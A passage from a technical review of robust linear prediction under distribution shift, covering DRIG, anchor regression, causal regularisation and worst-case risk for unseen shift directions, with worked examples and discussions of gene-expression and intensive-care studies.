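The price is easiest to see when $Y$ does not cause any of the covariates. Split $K_\gamma$ into a block $K_{XX}$ for the noise in $X$, a vector $K_{XY}$ and a number $K_{YY}$. Over DRIG's set, the causal parameter has a worst-case error of $K_{YY}$, while DRIG has

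$$K_{YY}-K_{XY}^\top K_{XX}^{-1}K_{XY}.$$

The second term is DRIG's gain from using the correlation between the two kinds of noise. If the environments shift only $X$, and do so in every direction, $K_{XX}$ grows with $\gamma$ while $K_{XY}$ stays fixed, so the gain shrinks toward zero and DRIG converges to the causal parameter. If the environments also disturb $Y$ or $H$, $K_{XY}$ may grow too, and the gain can persist however large $\gamma$ is.

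### A worked example with one covariate

Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with two environments and a single covariate:

$$X^0=\varepsilon_X,\qquad X^1=\varepsilon_X+\delta,\qquad Y^e=2X^e+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The noise terms $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The disturbance $\delta$ is independent of both and normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. The causal parameter is 2, and the environments have equal weight.

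The prediction error is $(2-b)u_X+u_Y$, and

$$K_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}1+0.625\gamma&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $a=b-2$, the objective is $(1+0.625\gamma)a^2-a+1$. Its derivative is zero at $a=0.5/(1+0.625\gamma)$, which gives

$$b^\gamma=2+\frac{0.5}{1+0.625\gamma}.$$

The coefficient falls from 2.50 on the reference data alone to 2.31 at $\gamma=1$ and 2.12 at $\gamma=5$, and approaches 2.

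The pooled second moment of the noise in $X$ is 1.625. Anchor regression at $\gamma=5$ adds only $4\times0.125$ to this for the mean shift, so its coefficient is $2+0.5/2.125=2.24$. Centring at the pooled mean instead would give 2.28, even closer to pooled least squares. Anchor regression does not scale the variance of $\delta$, which accounts for four fifths of the mean square of $\delta$.

If a new environment adds an independent shift to $X$, the mean squared errors depend only on the mean square of the shift. The set for $\gamma=5$ includes shifts with a mean square of up to 3.125, which is 2.5 times the mean square in environment 1.

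| Method | Coefficient | No shift | 1.25 (environment 1) | 3.125 (edge of DRIG's set) | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.73 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
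| Causal parameter | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the edge of the set, DRIG's error of 0.94 is the lowest any linear predictor can achieve. Anchor regression is only slightly better there than the causal parameter, and pooled least squares is worse than both. When nothing shifts, DRIG's error is about 19% higher than that of reference least squares, compared with 33% higher for the causal parameter.

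DRIG also predicts better than the causal parameter outside its robustness set, until the mean square of the shift exceeds 7.25, more than twice the guaranteed limit. Anchor regression is better than DRIG for shifts below about 1.8. An analyst who expects new environments to look like environment 1 should therefore choose a $\gamma$ of about 2, where DRIG coincides with group DRO.

DRIG's advantage over anchor regression depends on how much of the disturbance is a change in the mean. If $\delta$ were constant, the two methods would give the same result. Shen and colleagues repeat the example with a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.5. At $\gamma=5$, anchor regression then gives 2.328, against 2.332 for pooled least squares, so the penalty has almost no effect. DRIG gives 2.14, almost the same as with the larger mean.

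In a second example, environment 1 disturbs $Y$ as well. The disturbances of $X$ and $Y$ have means 0.5 and 0.1, variances 1 and 0.05, and covariance 0.1. Their second moments are therefore 1.25 for $X$, 0.06 for $Y$ and 0.15 for the product, which gives

$$K_5=\begin{pmatrix}4.125&0.875\\0.875&1.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Method | Coefficient | Error at the edge of DRIG's set |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference | 2.50 | 1.31 |
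| Least squares, pooled | 2.35 | 1.05 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 2.32 | 1.01 |
| Group DRO | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Causal parameter | 2.00 | 1.15 |

The causal parameter now does worse than everything except reference least squares, because its error includes the whole disturbance of $Y$. As $\gamma$ grows, the DRIG coefficient approaches $2+0.15/1.25=2.12$ rather than the causal value of 2, because a disturbance that raises $X$ by one unit tends to raise $Y$ by 0.12 units beyond the causal effect. Under strong shifts, this small difference in coefficients leads to a large difference in error. For the set with $\gamma=100$, the worst-case error is 2.99 for DRIG and 4.00 for the causal parameter.

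## DRIG's conditions, calibration and tests

DRIG's exact guarantee depends on the reference assumption, which in observed data requires $G^0\preceq G^e$ for every environment $e$. An analyst can check this condition by computing the eigenvalues of $G^e-G^0$ and looking for negative ones.

In the two-hospital example, hospital 1 adds random variation to the dose. The difference is

$$G^1-G^0=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\6&13\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&11\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

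with eigenvalues 4 and 0, so hospital 0 is a valid reference. Now suppose that outcomes are noisier at hospital 0, where $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 3 instead of 1. The lower right entry of the difference becomes 0 and the eigenvalues become 3.24 and $-1.24$. Neither hospital is now a valid reference. Comparing variances one at a time would miss the problem, because the dose varies more at hospital 1 and ventilator time varies equally at both.

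If environments differ in only a few directions, some true eigenvalues are zero, and sampling error can easily push their estimates slightly below zero. A slightly negative estimate is therefore weak evidence against the assumption, especially with many variables and few patients.

### Data without a reference environment

Shen and colleagues relax the assumption for data with several quiet environments, none of which is the smallest. Each quiet environment must have smaller second moments than every environment outside the quiet group, and smaller ones than the weighted average $\bar S$. For $\gamma\ge1$, the objective is then

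$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=\max_{k\ \text{quiet}}\Big\{R_k(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e\big(R_e(b)-R_k(b)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the maximum of the DRIG objectives with each quiet environment as the reference. If environment $k$ has the smallest risk of all environments at the coefficients computed with $k$ as the reference, those coefficients also minimise this maximum, and the guarantee holds with $S^k$ in place of $S^0$.

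Shen and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of three environments with ten variables each. No set had a valid reference, but all satisfied the two orderings, and at $\gamma=4$ the theorem's remaining condition held in 3,480 of them. The simulation is weak evidence of how often real data qualify, because they constructed the third environment to be larger than the other two in every direction. The relaxation doesn't help with only two environments, because the two orderings then hold only if one environment is already a valid reference.

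If neither condition holds, bounds on the objective remain. Let $K_1$ be the noise second-moment matrix of any training environment, and let $K_2$ be any matrix with $K_2\preceq S^e$ for every $e$. The smallest risk among the environments lies between $w^\top K_2w$ and $w^\top K_1w$, so for $\gamma\ge1$

$$w^\top\big[K_1+\gamma(\bar S-K_1)\big]w\ \le\ \mathcal L_\gamma(b)\ \le\ w^\top\big[K_2+\gamma(\bar S-K_2)\big]w .$$

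The bounds differ by $(\gamma-1)\,w^\top(K_1-K_2)w$. If the quiet environments are nearly alike, the two matrices can be close, which makes the guarantee almost exact. Otherwise, the objective can be far below the worst case the analyst cares about.

The two hospitals without a valid reference show how badly this can go. In the later version of DRIG, which subtracts the smallest risk at each $b$, the objective is

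$$(3-b)^2+2(1-b)^2+2+(\gamma-1)\,\big|(1-b)^2-1\big| .$$

The last term is zero where the two risks are equal, at $b=0$ and $b=2$. The coefficient therefore rises from $5/3$ at $\gamma=1$ to 2 at $\gamma=2$ and stays at 2 for larger $\gamma$, although the causal parameter is 1. In a new hospital where the outcome noise variance is 1 and the dose shift has a mean square of 5, the coefficient 2 has an error of 8.00, compared with 5.44 for pooled least squares.

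The 2023 version, with hospital 0 fixed as the reference, gives 1.29 at $\gamma=5$ and an error of 4.43. So does minimising the upper bound with

$$K_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which describes an imaginary hospital with the steadier dosing of hospital 0 and the steadier outcomes of hospital 1. The failure comes from the changing reference, which effectively turns DRIG into a penalty on unequal risks. When the eigenvalue check fails clearly, a fixed or imaginary reference seems safer than the smallest risk.

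### Convexity and sample size

With a valid reference, the DRIG objective is strictly convex for $\gamma\ge1$, so gradient descent finds its only minimum. The relaxed condition also gives a convex objective, since the maximum of convex functions is convex. Both results need only the ordering of the observed second-moment matrices, not the structural equations. Without that ordering, the objective can be non-convex. In the example with no valid reference, a second local minimum appears at $b=0$ once $\gamma$ exceeds 6.

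For estimation from samples, Shen and colleagues assume normal noise and enough cases in every environment. With $d$ covariates and $n_{\min}$ cases in the smallest environment, they show that with high probability

$$\|\hat b^\gamma-b^\gamma\|\le c_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_{\min}}},\qquad \big|\hat{\mathcal L}_\gamma(\hat b^\gamma)-\mathcal L_\gamma(b^\gamma)\big|\le c_2\,\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_{\min}}}.$$

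As with anchor regression, the smallest environment limits the precision. Halving either bound takes four times as many cases there.

The constants also depend on how much the environments differ. Both grow as the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\sum_e\omega^eG^e-\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}G^0$$

approaches zero. At large $\gamma$ this matrix is nearly the average difference from the reference, so a direction in which the environments hardly differ makes the estimate unstable. The reference sample deserves particular care too, because the objective subtracts $\gamma-1$ times its second moments. At $\gamma=5$, an error in those moments enters four times over, apart from the reference's own share of the pooled average.

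### The limit of infinite penalty

As $\gamma$ grows, DRIG approaches coefficients that make the average gradient equal to the reference gradient. Write $\Delta=\sum_e\omega^e(G^e-G^0)$ for the average difference in observed second moments. If $\Delta_{XX}$ is invertible, the limit is $b^\infty=\Delta_{XX}^{-1}\Delta_{XY}$. Substituting $Y=X^\top b^*+\varepsilon_Y$ shows how far this is from the causal parameter $b^*$:

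$$b^\infty=b^*+\Delta_{XX}^{-1}\big(T_{XX}D_{XY}+T_{XY}D_{YY}\big).$$

Here $D=\sum_e\omega^e(S^e-S^0)$ is the average difference in the noise, and $T=(\mathrm{Id}-\mathbf B)^{-1}$ contains the total effects of the noise terms on the variables. The bias therefore comes from two terms. $D_{XY}$ is non-zero if the environments change how the noise in $X$ and the noise in $Y$ move together, and $T_{XY}D_{YY}$ is non-zero if $Y$ shifts and also influences a covariate.

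If only the covariates shift, and they shift in every direction, both terms vanish and DRIG recovers $b^*$. It also recovers $b^*$ if $Y$ shifts independently of $X$ and causes none of the covariates. A shift in the hidden confounder usually prevents recovery. In the earlier case where severity also varied more at hospital 1, $D_{XY}/D_{XX}$ is $2/3$, so equal gradients gave 1.67 instead of 1. The bias can also arise without confounding. If the outcome causes $X$, with $X=Y+\varepsilon_X$, and the noise variances of both variables rise by the same amount, the causal parameter is 0 but the limit is $1/2$.

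The bias shrinks when the covariates shift much more strongly than $Y$ and $H$. Shen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for systems with many covariates and a few hidden variables that each slightly affect many covariates.

Partial recovery is possible if some covariates never shift. Suppose that $Y$ and $H$ do not shift, and that the covariates are uncorrelated with one another, as are their shifts. Then for covariate $i$,

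$$b_i^\gamma-b_i^*=\frac{\mathbb E[X_i^0\varepsilon_Y]}{\mathbb E[(X_i^0)^2]+\gamma\,\Delta_{ii}} .$$

If a covariate shifts, then $\Delta_{ii}>0$, so its bias falls to zero as $\gamma$ grows. Otherwise, it keeps its least-squares bias, which is zero only if nothing confounds the covariate with $Y$.

With a valid reference, the robustness guarantee holds at every finite $\gamma$ without these recovery conditions, even if the limit is biased or the data cannot determine $b^*$. Recovering $b^*$ also doesn't ensure a bounded error. If $Y$ shifts independently of $X$ and causes no covariate, DRIG converges to $b^*$ as $\gamma$ increases, but the worst-case error grows without bound because the robustness set allows ever larger shifts of $Y$ that no coefficients can offset.

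### Calibration with data from the new hospital

When there are no data from the new hospital, Shen and colleagues leave the choice of $\gamma$ to expert knowledge. But a hospital that wants to predict heart rates two days after admission gets its patients' early measurements before their outcomes. It may therefore have many unlabelled patients, for whom it knows only $X$, and a few labelled ones, for whom it also knows $Y$.

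DRIG-A uses both groups to choose the weights and the penalty together. It replaces each product $\gamma\omega^e$ with a free non-negative weight $a_e$, which gives the second-moment matrix

$$J=G^0+\sum_ea_e(G^e-G^0).$$

With $n_u$ unlabelled and $n_l$ labelled patients, it chooses the weights that minimise

$$n_u\|J_{XX}-\hat G_{XX}\|^2+n_l\Big(2\|J_{XY}-\hat G_{XY}\|^2+(J_{YY}-\hat G_{YY})^2\Big),$$

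where $\hat G$ is the estimate from the new hospital and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is a sum of squared entries. The weights add up to $\gamma$. DRIG-A can run with no labelled patients at all, since the second part then drops out. Its weakness is that it has so few weights. Four training regions provide only three useful ones, because the reference's difference from itself is zero, but the second-moment matrix of 31 covariates has 496 distinct entries to match.

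DRIG-A+ replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix $\Gamma_X$ for the covariates and a number $\gamma_Y$ for the outcome. With a valid reference, the coefficients are

$$b=\big(G^0_{XX}+\Gamma_X\Delta_{XX}\Gamma_X\big)^{-1}\big(G^0_{XY}+\gamma_Y\Gamma_X\Delta_{XY}\big).$$

Setting $\Gamma_X=\sqrt\gamma\,\mathrm{Id}$ and $\gamma_Y=\sqrt\gamma$ gives ordinary DRIG. Otherwise the analyst chooses $\Gamma_X$ so that the first bracket equals the covariates' second moments at the new hospital, which the analyst can estimate well from unlabelled patients. Only $\gamma_Y$ depends on the labelled patients. An exact match requires $\Delta_{XX}$ to be invertible and the new hospital's covariates to have second moments at least as large as the reference's.

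The natural competitor is least squares at the new hospital, with $\hat G_{XX}$ from the unlabelled patients and $\hat G_{XY}$ from the labelled ones. It has to estimate $d$ covariances from very few outcomes, whereas DRIG-A+ estimates one number and takes the rest from the training data. DRIG-A+ therefore has less variance but may be biased. Shen and colleagues show that with at least two covariates, bounded second moments and coefficients, known training distributions and enough unlabelled patients, DRIG-A+ has the lower expected error for sufficiently small $n_l$ if

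$$\operatorname{Cov}(X^{\text{new}}Y^{\text{new}})\succ hh^\top,\qquad h=\mathbb E[X^{\text{new}}Y^{\text{new}}]-\mathbb E[X^0Y^0].$$

In words, the products of covariates and outcome must vary more between patients than their averages differ between the new hospital and the reference.

The proof shows that DRIG-A+ is better while $n_l$ is below the ratio of the sampling variance it avoids to the squared bias it introduces. The condition guarantees only that this ratio exceeds 1, which is enough for an advantage with a single labelled patient. Whether the advantage lasts to 50 patients depends on the data. In a simulation with 20 covariates and 50 labelled cases, DRIG-A+ had consistently lower test errors than least squares.

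The flexibility of DRIG-A+ makes its coefficients harder to interpret. Even if the training data identify the causal parameter $b^*$, the DRIG-A+ coefficients approach $\gamma_Y\Gamma_X^{-1}b^*$ as the penalty grows, which generally differs from $b^*$.

In DRIG for continuous anchors, the second penalty enlarges the robustness set by the penalty's strength times the second moments of the shifts that the anchors cause. The guarantee requires the anchors to be independent of the noise within each environment. Shen and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version, in which the covariates were nonlinear transformations of variables in a linear system. At $\gamma=5$, cubic polynomials fitted by DRIG did best among the methods compared. Linear DRIG did reasonably well when a straight line approximated the true relation and much worse when it did not.

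### Causal regularisation

The objective for two environments is older than DRIG. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, take one undisturbed environment and one in which the covariates shift, and minimise

$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(b)+R_0(b)\big)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(R_1(b)-R_0(b)\big)=R_0(b)+\tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\big(R_1(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

This is DRIG with equal weights and $\gamma=1+\lambda$. Kania and Wit show that it equals the worst-case error over covariate shifts with second moments up to $(1+\lambda)/2$ times those in environment 1. They also bound the error in finite samples and prove that cross-validation is enough to attain these bounds.

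Their model allows hidden confounding but no shift of $Y$, and Kennerberg and Wit kept that restriction when they extended the method to several environments. With two environments, DRIG therefore extends the guarantee for an existing estimator to cover shifts of $Y$ and $H$ as well.

Berarducci and colleagues remove the need for a reference environment. They take the difference between the two environments' covariate matrices and replace its negative eigenvalues with their absolute values. The resulting penalty is convex and centred on the coefficients at which the two gradients agree. If one hospital varies the dose of one drug and a second hospital varies another, neither hospital is a valid reference for DRIG, but this penalty treats both differences as directions of possible shift. It also gives a sensible answer in the failed example above, moving the coefficient from $5/3$ towards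 1, because the difference in outcome noise does not enter the penalty.

The DRIG paper's rule for choosing the penalty strength is less convincing. It minimises the penalty term on held-out data and ignores the ordinary prediction error. With unlimited data, it would always choose the largest strength available, even if future shifts were small. It chose the largest candidate, 30, in two of the paper's simulations.

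### The gene-perturbation study

Shen and colleagues' first test on real data uses an experiment in which biologists disabled genes one at a time in human retinal cells and measured the activity of the others. Shen and colleagues kept the 10 most active genes and predicted one from the other nine. Disabling the chosen gene barely changed the variability of the other nine, which suggests that it does not influence them. The training data consist of 11,485 undisturbed cells and 10 environments of 100 to 500 cells, with a different one of the 10 genes disabled in each. In each of the hundreds of test environments, the disabled gene was outside the 10.

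From these, Shen and colleagues selected the 50 environments in which least squares on the undisturbed cells had the largest errors. DRIG's worst error across these environments fell as $\gamma$ rose to about 5, then levelled off. Anchor regression improved in the same way but had a larger worst error, and group DRO did worse than both. DRIG also predicted better than anchor regression in most of the 50 environments. When the researchers pooled the environments and labelled a small sample, DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ beat every method that used only the training data, and DRIG-A+ was the better of the two.

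Selecting the environments where least squares fails worst exaggerates the advantage over least squares, because some other method will almost certainly look better there. Larger values of $\gamma$ benefit most, since they move the coefficients furthest from the least-squares solution. The selection may also favor DRIG over anchor regression, because the same $\gamma$ moves DRIG further from least squares whenever the environments differ mainly in their variances. Shen and colleagues' plots of individual environments show the error rising steadily with $\gamma$ in some of them.

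Berarducci and colleagues compared causal regularisation with least squares on data from the same experiment. They trained on the 11,485 undisturbed cells and 1,120 cells from interventions on four of the nine predictor genes, then tested on all 417 remaining environments. Least squares did better in about 75% of them, but most differences were small, and the largest ones favoured causal regularisation. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, least squares did better in 23%.

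These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, since a minimax method should give up some accuracy in ordinary environments to do better in extreme ones. The two studies differ in training data and method, so Berarducci and colleagues' percentages are not an estimate of DRIG's success rate. But they show that performance in the 50 hardest environments is a poor guide to performance in a typical one. A biologist who has thousands of cells and wants good predictions after most interventions may do better with least squares.

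It is also unclear whether the reference assumption holds in this study. In Shen and colleagues' comparison of variances, only the predicted gene consistently varied more in the interventional environments than in the undisturbed cells. Where another gene varied less, the assumption could hold only if a shift in that gene's mean made up the difference. The results are therefore evidence that the DRIG objective works on these data, but not a clean test of the theorem.

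### The small intensive-care study

Shen and colleagues' second study predicts a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The training data cover 784 patients from four regions of the United States, and each region is an environment. The test data cover 67 patients from a Boston hospital. The 31 covariates include 17 measurements and patient characteristics, such as sodium, respiratory rate and age. The other 14 are indicators of missing values.

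DRIG had a lower test error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled least squares. DRIG's largest errors for individual patients were also smaller. One would expect this pattern if the regions differed more in their variances than in their means.

However, Shen and colleagues state that the reference assumption does not hold here. With 31 covariates and an outcome, one region would need the smallest second moments in every direction of a 32-dimensional space, which is unlikely for four groups of hospitals. The exact guarantee therefore doesn't explain the result. The regions also average only 196 patients, so the estimated second moments are noisy.

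The test set is even smaller, with 67 patients. If prediction errors are roughly normal, its mean squared error has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/67}$, or 17% of its value. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, but modest differences could still be due to chance. The test set also comes from a single hospital, so it covers only one shift. A method that does well in Boston might do badly at another hospital, so supporting a worst-case claim requires many target hospitals. The later study of nine intensive-care databases comes closer to meeting this requirement.

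## Shifts in directions the training data never showed

Anchor regression and DRIG each define a robustness set whose worst-case error an analyst can compute from training data, but a new hospital may differ from the training hospitals in ways that lie outside the set. Kostin and colleagues object that earlier work analysed only cases where the worst-case error can be computed. They ask how well any method could do when covariates shift in directions that never varied in training, and how far existing methods fall short of that limit.

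### What the training data leave open

Their model is

$$X^e=A^e+\eta,\qquad Y^e=X^{e\top}b^*+\xi .$$

$A^e$ now denotes the shift itself, which is not directly observed. It is independent of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$, which have mean zero and the same distribution in every environment. A hidden confounder may make $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. The reference environment has no shift. Shifts act only on the covariates, so the model excludes the shifts of $Y$ and $H$ that anchor regression and DRIG allow.

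Suppose that the shift in the new data satisfies $\mathbb E[AA^\top]\preceq M$. With $\Sigma_\eta$ for the covariance of $\eta$, $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ for its covariance with $\xi$, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ for the variance of $\xi$, the worst-case error of $b$, which they call the robust risk, is

$$(b^*-b)^\top(\Sigma_\eta+M)(b^*-b)+2(b^*-b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi}+\sigma_\xi^2=R_0(b)+(b^*-b)^\top M(b^*-b).$$

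The reference data give $R_0(b)$, the error without a shift. The other term depends on $b^*$, which the training data may determine only in part. In the reference environment, $\mathbb E[X^0Y^0]=\Sigma_\eta b^*+\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$. A shift adds $\mathbb E[A^eA^{e\top}]\,b^*$ to this, so subtracting the reference moment from the shifted one determines $b^*$ only along the directions in which $A^e$ varied. Let $\mathcal S$ be the span of those directions and $b^{\mathcal S}$ the projection of $b^*$ onto it. We can add any vector orthogonal to $\mathcal S$ to $b^*$, adjust the noise covariances to compensate, and get a different causal model with the same means and second moments in every training environment.

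If $M$ stays within $\mathcal S$, all of these models give the same robust risk, so the analyst can compute it without knowing $b^*$. This is always the case for anchor regression and DRIG because they take $M$ to be a multiple of the training shifts. If $M$ includes other directions, the models give different robust risks and the training data cannot determine which is right. The robust risk is then *partially identified*: the data narrow it down only to a set of values.

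### Two drugs, one of which never varied

Suppose that two hospitals give the same two drugs. Hospital 1 adds a random term $A$ with mean square 2 to the first dose, and hospital 0 adds nothing. Their practice for the second drug is identical. At both hospitals,

$$X_1=A+\eta_1,\qquad X_2=\eta_2,\qquad Y=X_1+cX_2+\eta_1+(1-c)\eta_2+\varepsilon,$$

where $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1. The terms in $\eta$ reflect two unrecorded aspects of severity that affect both the doses and the time on the ventilator. The first drug has an effect of 1 and the second an effect of $c$. But $X_2$ equals $\eta_2$ at both hospitals, so $cX_2+(1-c)\eta_2$ is just $X_2$, and

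$$Y=X_1+X_2+\eta_1+\varepsilon$$

whatever $c$ is. The training data are therefore exactly the same if the second drug adds a day per unit ($c=1$), does nothing ($c=0$) or saves a day ($c=-1$). In the last two cases, patients on high doses stay longer only because they are sicker.

Now let a new hospital shift both doses independently, with mean squares of 5 for the first and $\gamma'$ for the second. The mean squared error is

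$$(2-b_1)^2+(1-b_2)^2+1+5(1-b_1)^2+\gamma'(c-b_2)^2 .$$

With equal weights, DRIG at $\gamma=5$ minimises everything except the last term and gives $b=(1.17,\,1)$. Anchor regression gives the same coefficients if hospital 1 instead raises the first dose by a constant $\sqrt2$ and the analyst centres the data at hospital 0. The table shows the error with $b_1=1.17$, and its last three columns use $\gamma'=4$.

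| Coefficient of the second drug | Second dose unshifted | $c=1$ | $c=0$ | $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DRIG) | 1.83 | 1.83 | 5.83 | 17.83 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 6.83 | 2.83 | 6.83 |

DRIG's coefficient is exactly right if the second drug lengthens the stay by a day per unit, but badly wrong if the drug shortens the stay. More training patients from these two hospitals would not help.

Without some limit on $c$, there is no best choice either. The term $\gamma'(c-b_2)^2$ grows without bound as $|c|$ grows, so every coefficient has an infinite worst case. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the length of the causal vector is at most a known constant, $\|b^*\|\le C$. In the example $b^{\mathcal S}=(1,0)$, and $C=\sqrt2$ leaves $|c|\le1$. The worst value of $c$ has size 1 and the opposite sign to $b_2$, so the last term becomes $\gamma'(1+|b_2|)^2$. The best coefficient is then

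$$b_2=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1-\gamma'}{1+\gamma'}\Big\}.$$

The coefficient $b_2$ is 1 when the second dose cannot shift, 0.33 at $\gamma'=0.5$, and 0 for $\gamma'\ge 1$. A model with $b_2=0$ ignores the second dose, which the paper calls abstaining in that direction.

### The worst-case robust risk

The general result has the same form. Write the limit on the new shifts as $M=\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma'\Pi$, where $M_{\text{seen}}$ covers directions in $\mathcal S$ and $\Pi$ projects onto the unseen directions in which the new data may shift. The part of $b^*$ outside $\mathcal S$ has length at most $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\|b^{\mathcal S}\|^2}$. The *worst-case robust risk* is the largest robust risk among all the causal models that fit the training data:

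$$W(b)=R_0(b)+\gamma\,(b^{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(b^{\mathcal S}-b)+\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|\Pi b\|\big)^2 .$$

The derivation starts by writing each candidate causal vector as $b^{\mathcal S}+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ orthogonal to $\mathcal S$. All candidates have the same $R_0(b)$ because they share the same reference data, and $M_{\text{seen}}$ removes $\alpha$ from the middle term. The only term that still depends on $\alpha$ is $\gamma'\|\Pi(\alpha-b)\|^2$, which is largest when $\alpha$ has length $C_{\ker}$ and points in the opposite direction to $\Pi b$.

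If $\gamma M_{\text{seen}}$ is DRIG's own limit, the first two terms are the DRIG objective. Expanding the last term gives a constant, a ridge penalty $\gamma'\|\Pi b\|^2$, and a penalty $2\gamma'C_{\ker}\|\Pi b\|$ that can set $\Pi b$, the unseen part, exactly to zero, much as a lasso does. The new predictor moves towards the causal coefficients in directions where the training data identify them, and towards zero in the others.

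For large $\gamma'$ the minimiser has a closed form. Let the columns of $T$ span every direction orthogonal to the unseen shifts, and let $g=\mathbb E[X^0(Y^0-X^{0\top}b^{\mathcal S})]$. Then

$$b=b^{\mathcal S}+T\big[T^\top(\Sigma_\eta+\gamma M_{\text{seen}})T\big]^{-1}T^\top g .$$

This is DRIG under the restriction $\Pi b=0$. The restriction does not apply to covariates that never shifted in training and will not shift later, so the model can use them fully even though their causal coefficients are unknown. For smaller $\gamma'$ there is generally no formula for the minimiser, but $W$ is convex and can be minimised numerically.

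The minimum of $W$ is also a limit on every other method that produces a linear predictor. Any such method chooses $b$ from the training data, which are the same under all the candidate models, and under at least one of them the error can come as close as we like to $W(b)$ or reach it. Let $V(b)$ be the first two terms of $W$. Kostin and colleagues prove that

$$\min_bW(b)\ \begin{cases}=\gamma'C_{\ker}^2+\min_{\Pi b=0}V(b)&\text{for large }\gamma',\\[2pt]\ge\gamma'C_{\ker}^2+\min_bV(b)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

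When shifts occur only in directions seen in the training data, the best achievable error levels off as $\gamma$ grows. If there are shifts in unseen directions, this error keeps growing in proportion to $\gamma'$ unless $C_{\ker}=0$.

"Large" means that $2\gamma'C_{\ker}$ is at least the length of the gradient of $V$ in the unseen directions, evaluated at the abstaining coefficients. In the example, this happens at $\gamma'=1$. The theorem's threshold is 2, which is high enough here, but it uses only the part of $g$ in the unseen directions and can be too low when seen and unseen covariates are correlated.

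### Optimal for tiny unseen shifts, poor for large ones

In the two-drug example, the worst-case errors over $|c|\le1$ are as follows.

| $\gamma'$ | Best $b_2$ | Best achievable error | DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | Pooled least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.17 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.83 | 5.83 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.83 | 17.83 | 18.50 |

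DRIG is almost optimal at $\gamma'=0.1$ and has more than twice the best achievable error at $\gamma'=4$. For DRIG, and for anchor regression when the training shifts are changes in the mean, the worst-case error is a constant plus

$$\gamma'\Big(C_{\ker}+\big\|\Pi(\Sigma_\eta+\gamma M_{\text{seen}})^{-1}g\big\|\Big)^2 .$$

As $\gamma'$ grows, the best achievable error rises at this same rate at first and eventually at the rate $C_{\ker}^2$. In the example the two rates are 4 and 1. (The paper writes the initial rate as the limit of the error divided by $\gamma'$, which leaves out the constant.) DRIG's error and the best achievable error have the same initial rate because DRIG already minimises $V$. A small step away from DRIG's coefficients can reduce the unseen term by an amount of order $\gamma'$ times the size of the step, and the best step is of order $\gamma'$, so the gain is only of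 order $\gamma'^2$.

Pooled least squares follows the same formula with $\gamma=1$ inside the norm. It still does worse than DRIG on the seen part of the shift, where its error grows with $\gamma$ while DRIG's levels off. On the unseen part, DRIG has no general advantage and can be more sensitive to the shift. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have correlation 0.5 and the rest of the example is unchanged, the coefficient of the second drug is 1.29 with pooled least squares and 1.43 with DRIG. The DRIG penalty discourages the model from using the first dose as a sign of severity, so the model relies more on the second dose for this. Pooled least squares has the smaller worst-case error once $\gamma'$ exceeds about 0.73.

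### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 human leukaemia cells, in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. They kept the 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells and predicted each one using the three others most strongly related to it as covariates. Each training set contained 10,691 undisturbed cells and only 20 in which one of the three covariates had been suppressed. The test cells came from the same intervention, from interventions on the other two covariates, or from a mixture, so that 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them had shifted in an unseen direction. They varied the strength of the shift by keeping only the test cells closest to the undisturbed average of the suppressed gene, from 10% to 90% of the total. They averaged the errors over the 28 target genes and the three choices of training intervention.

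With no unseen directions, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When 33% or more of the directions were unseen, both had larger errors than ordinary least squares, and the new estimator had the smallest error. Its advantage grew with the share of unseen directions. As the shifts became stronger, its error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose significantly. The paper plots the errors on a scale from 0.1 to 0.5 but does not tabulate them.

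The ranking agrees with the theory, and the correlated example suggests why least squares could beat the robust methods. The methods' strengths are harder to compare, because all three robust methods used $\gamma=50$, but the new estimator applied it to an identity matrix, while DRIG applies it to a weighted average of the training shifts. If the weights follow the sample sizes, the 20 suppressed cells get a weight of 0.19%, and DRIG's robustness set extends only about 9% of the way from the undisturbed cells to the training intervention. The new estimator also shrinks coefficients, and the experiment did not include ridge regression, so it is unclear how much of the gain shrinkage alone would have produced.

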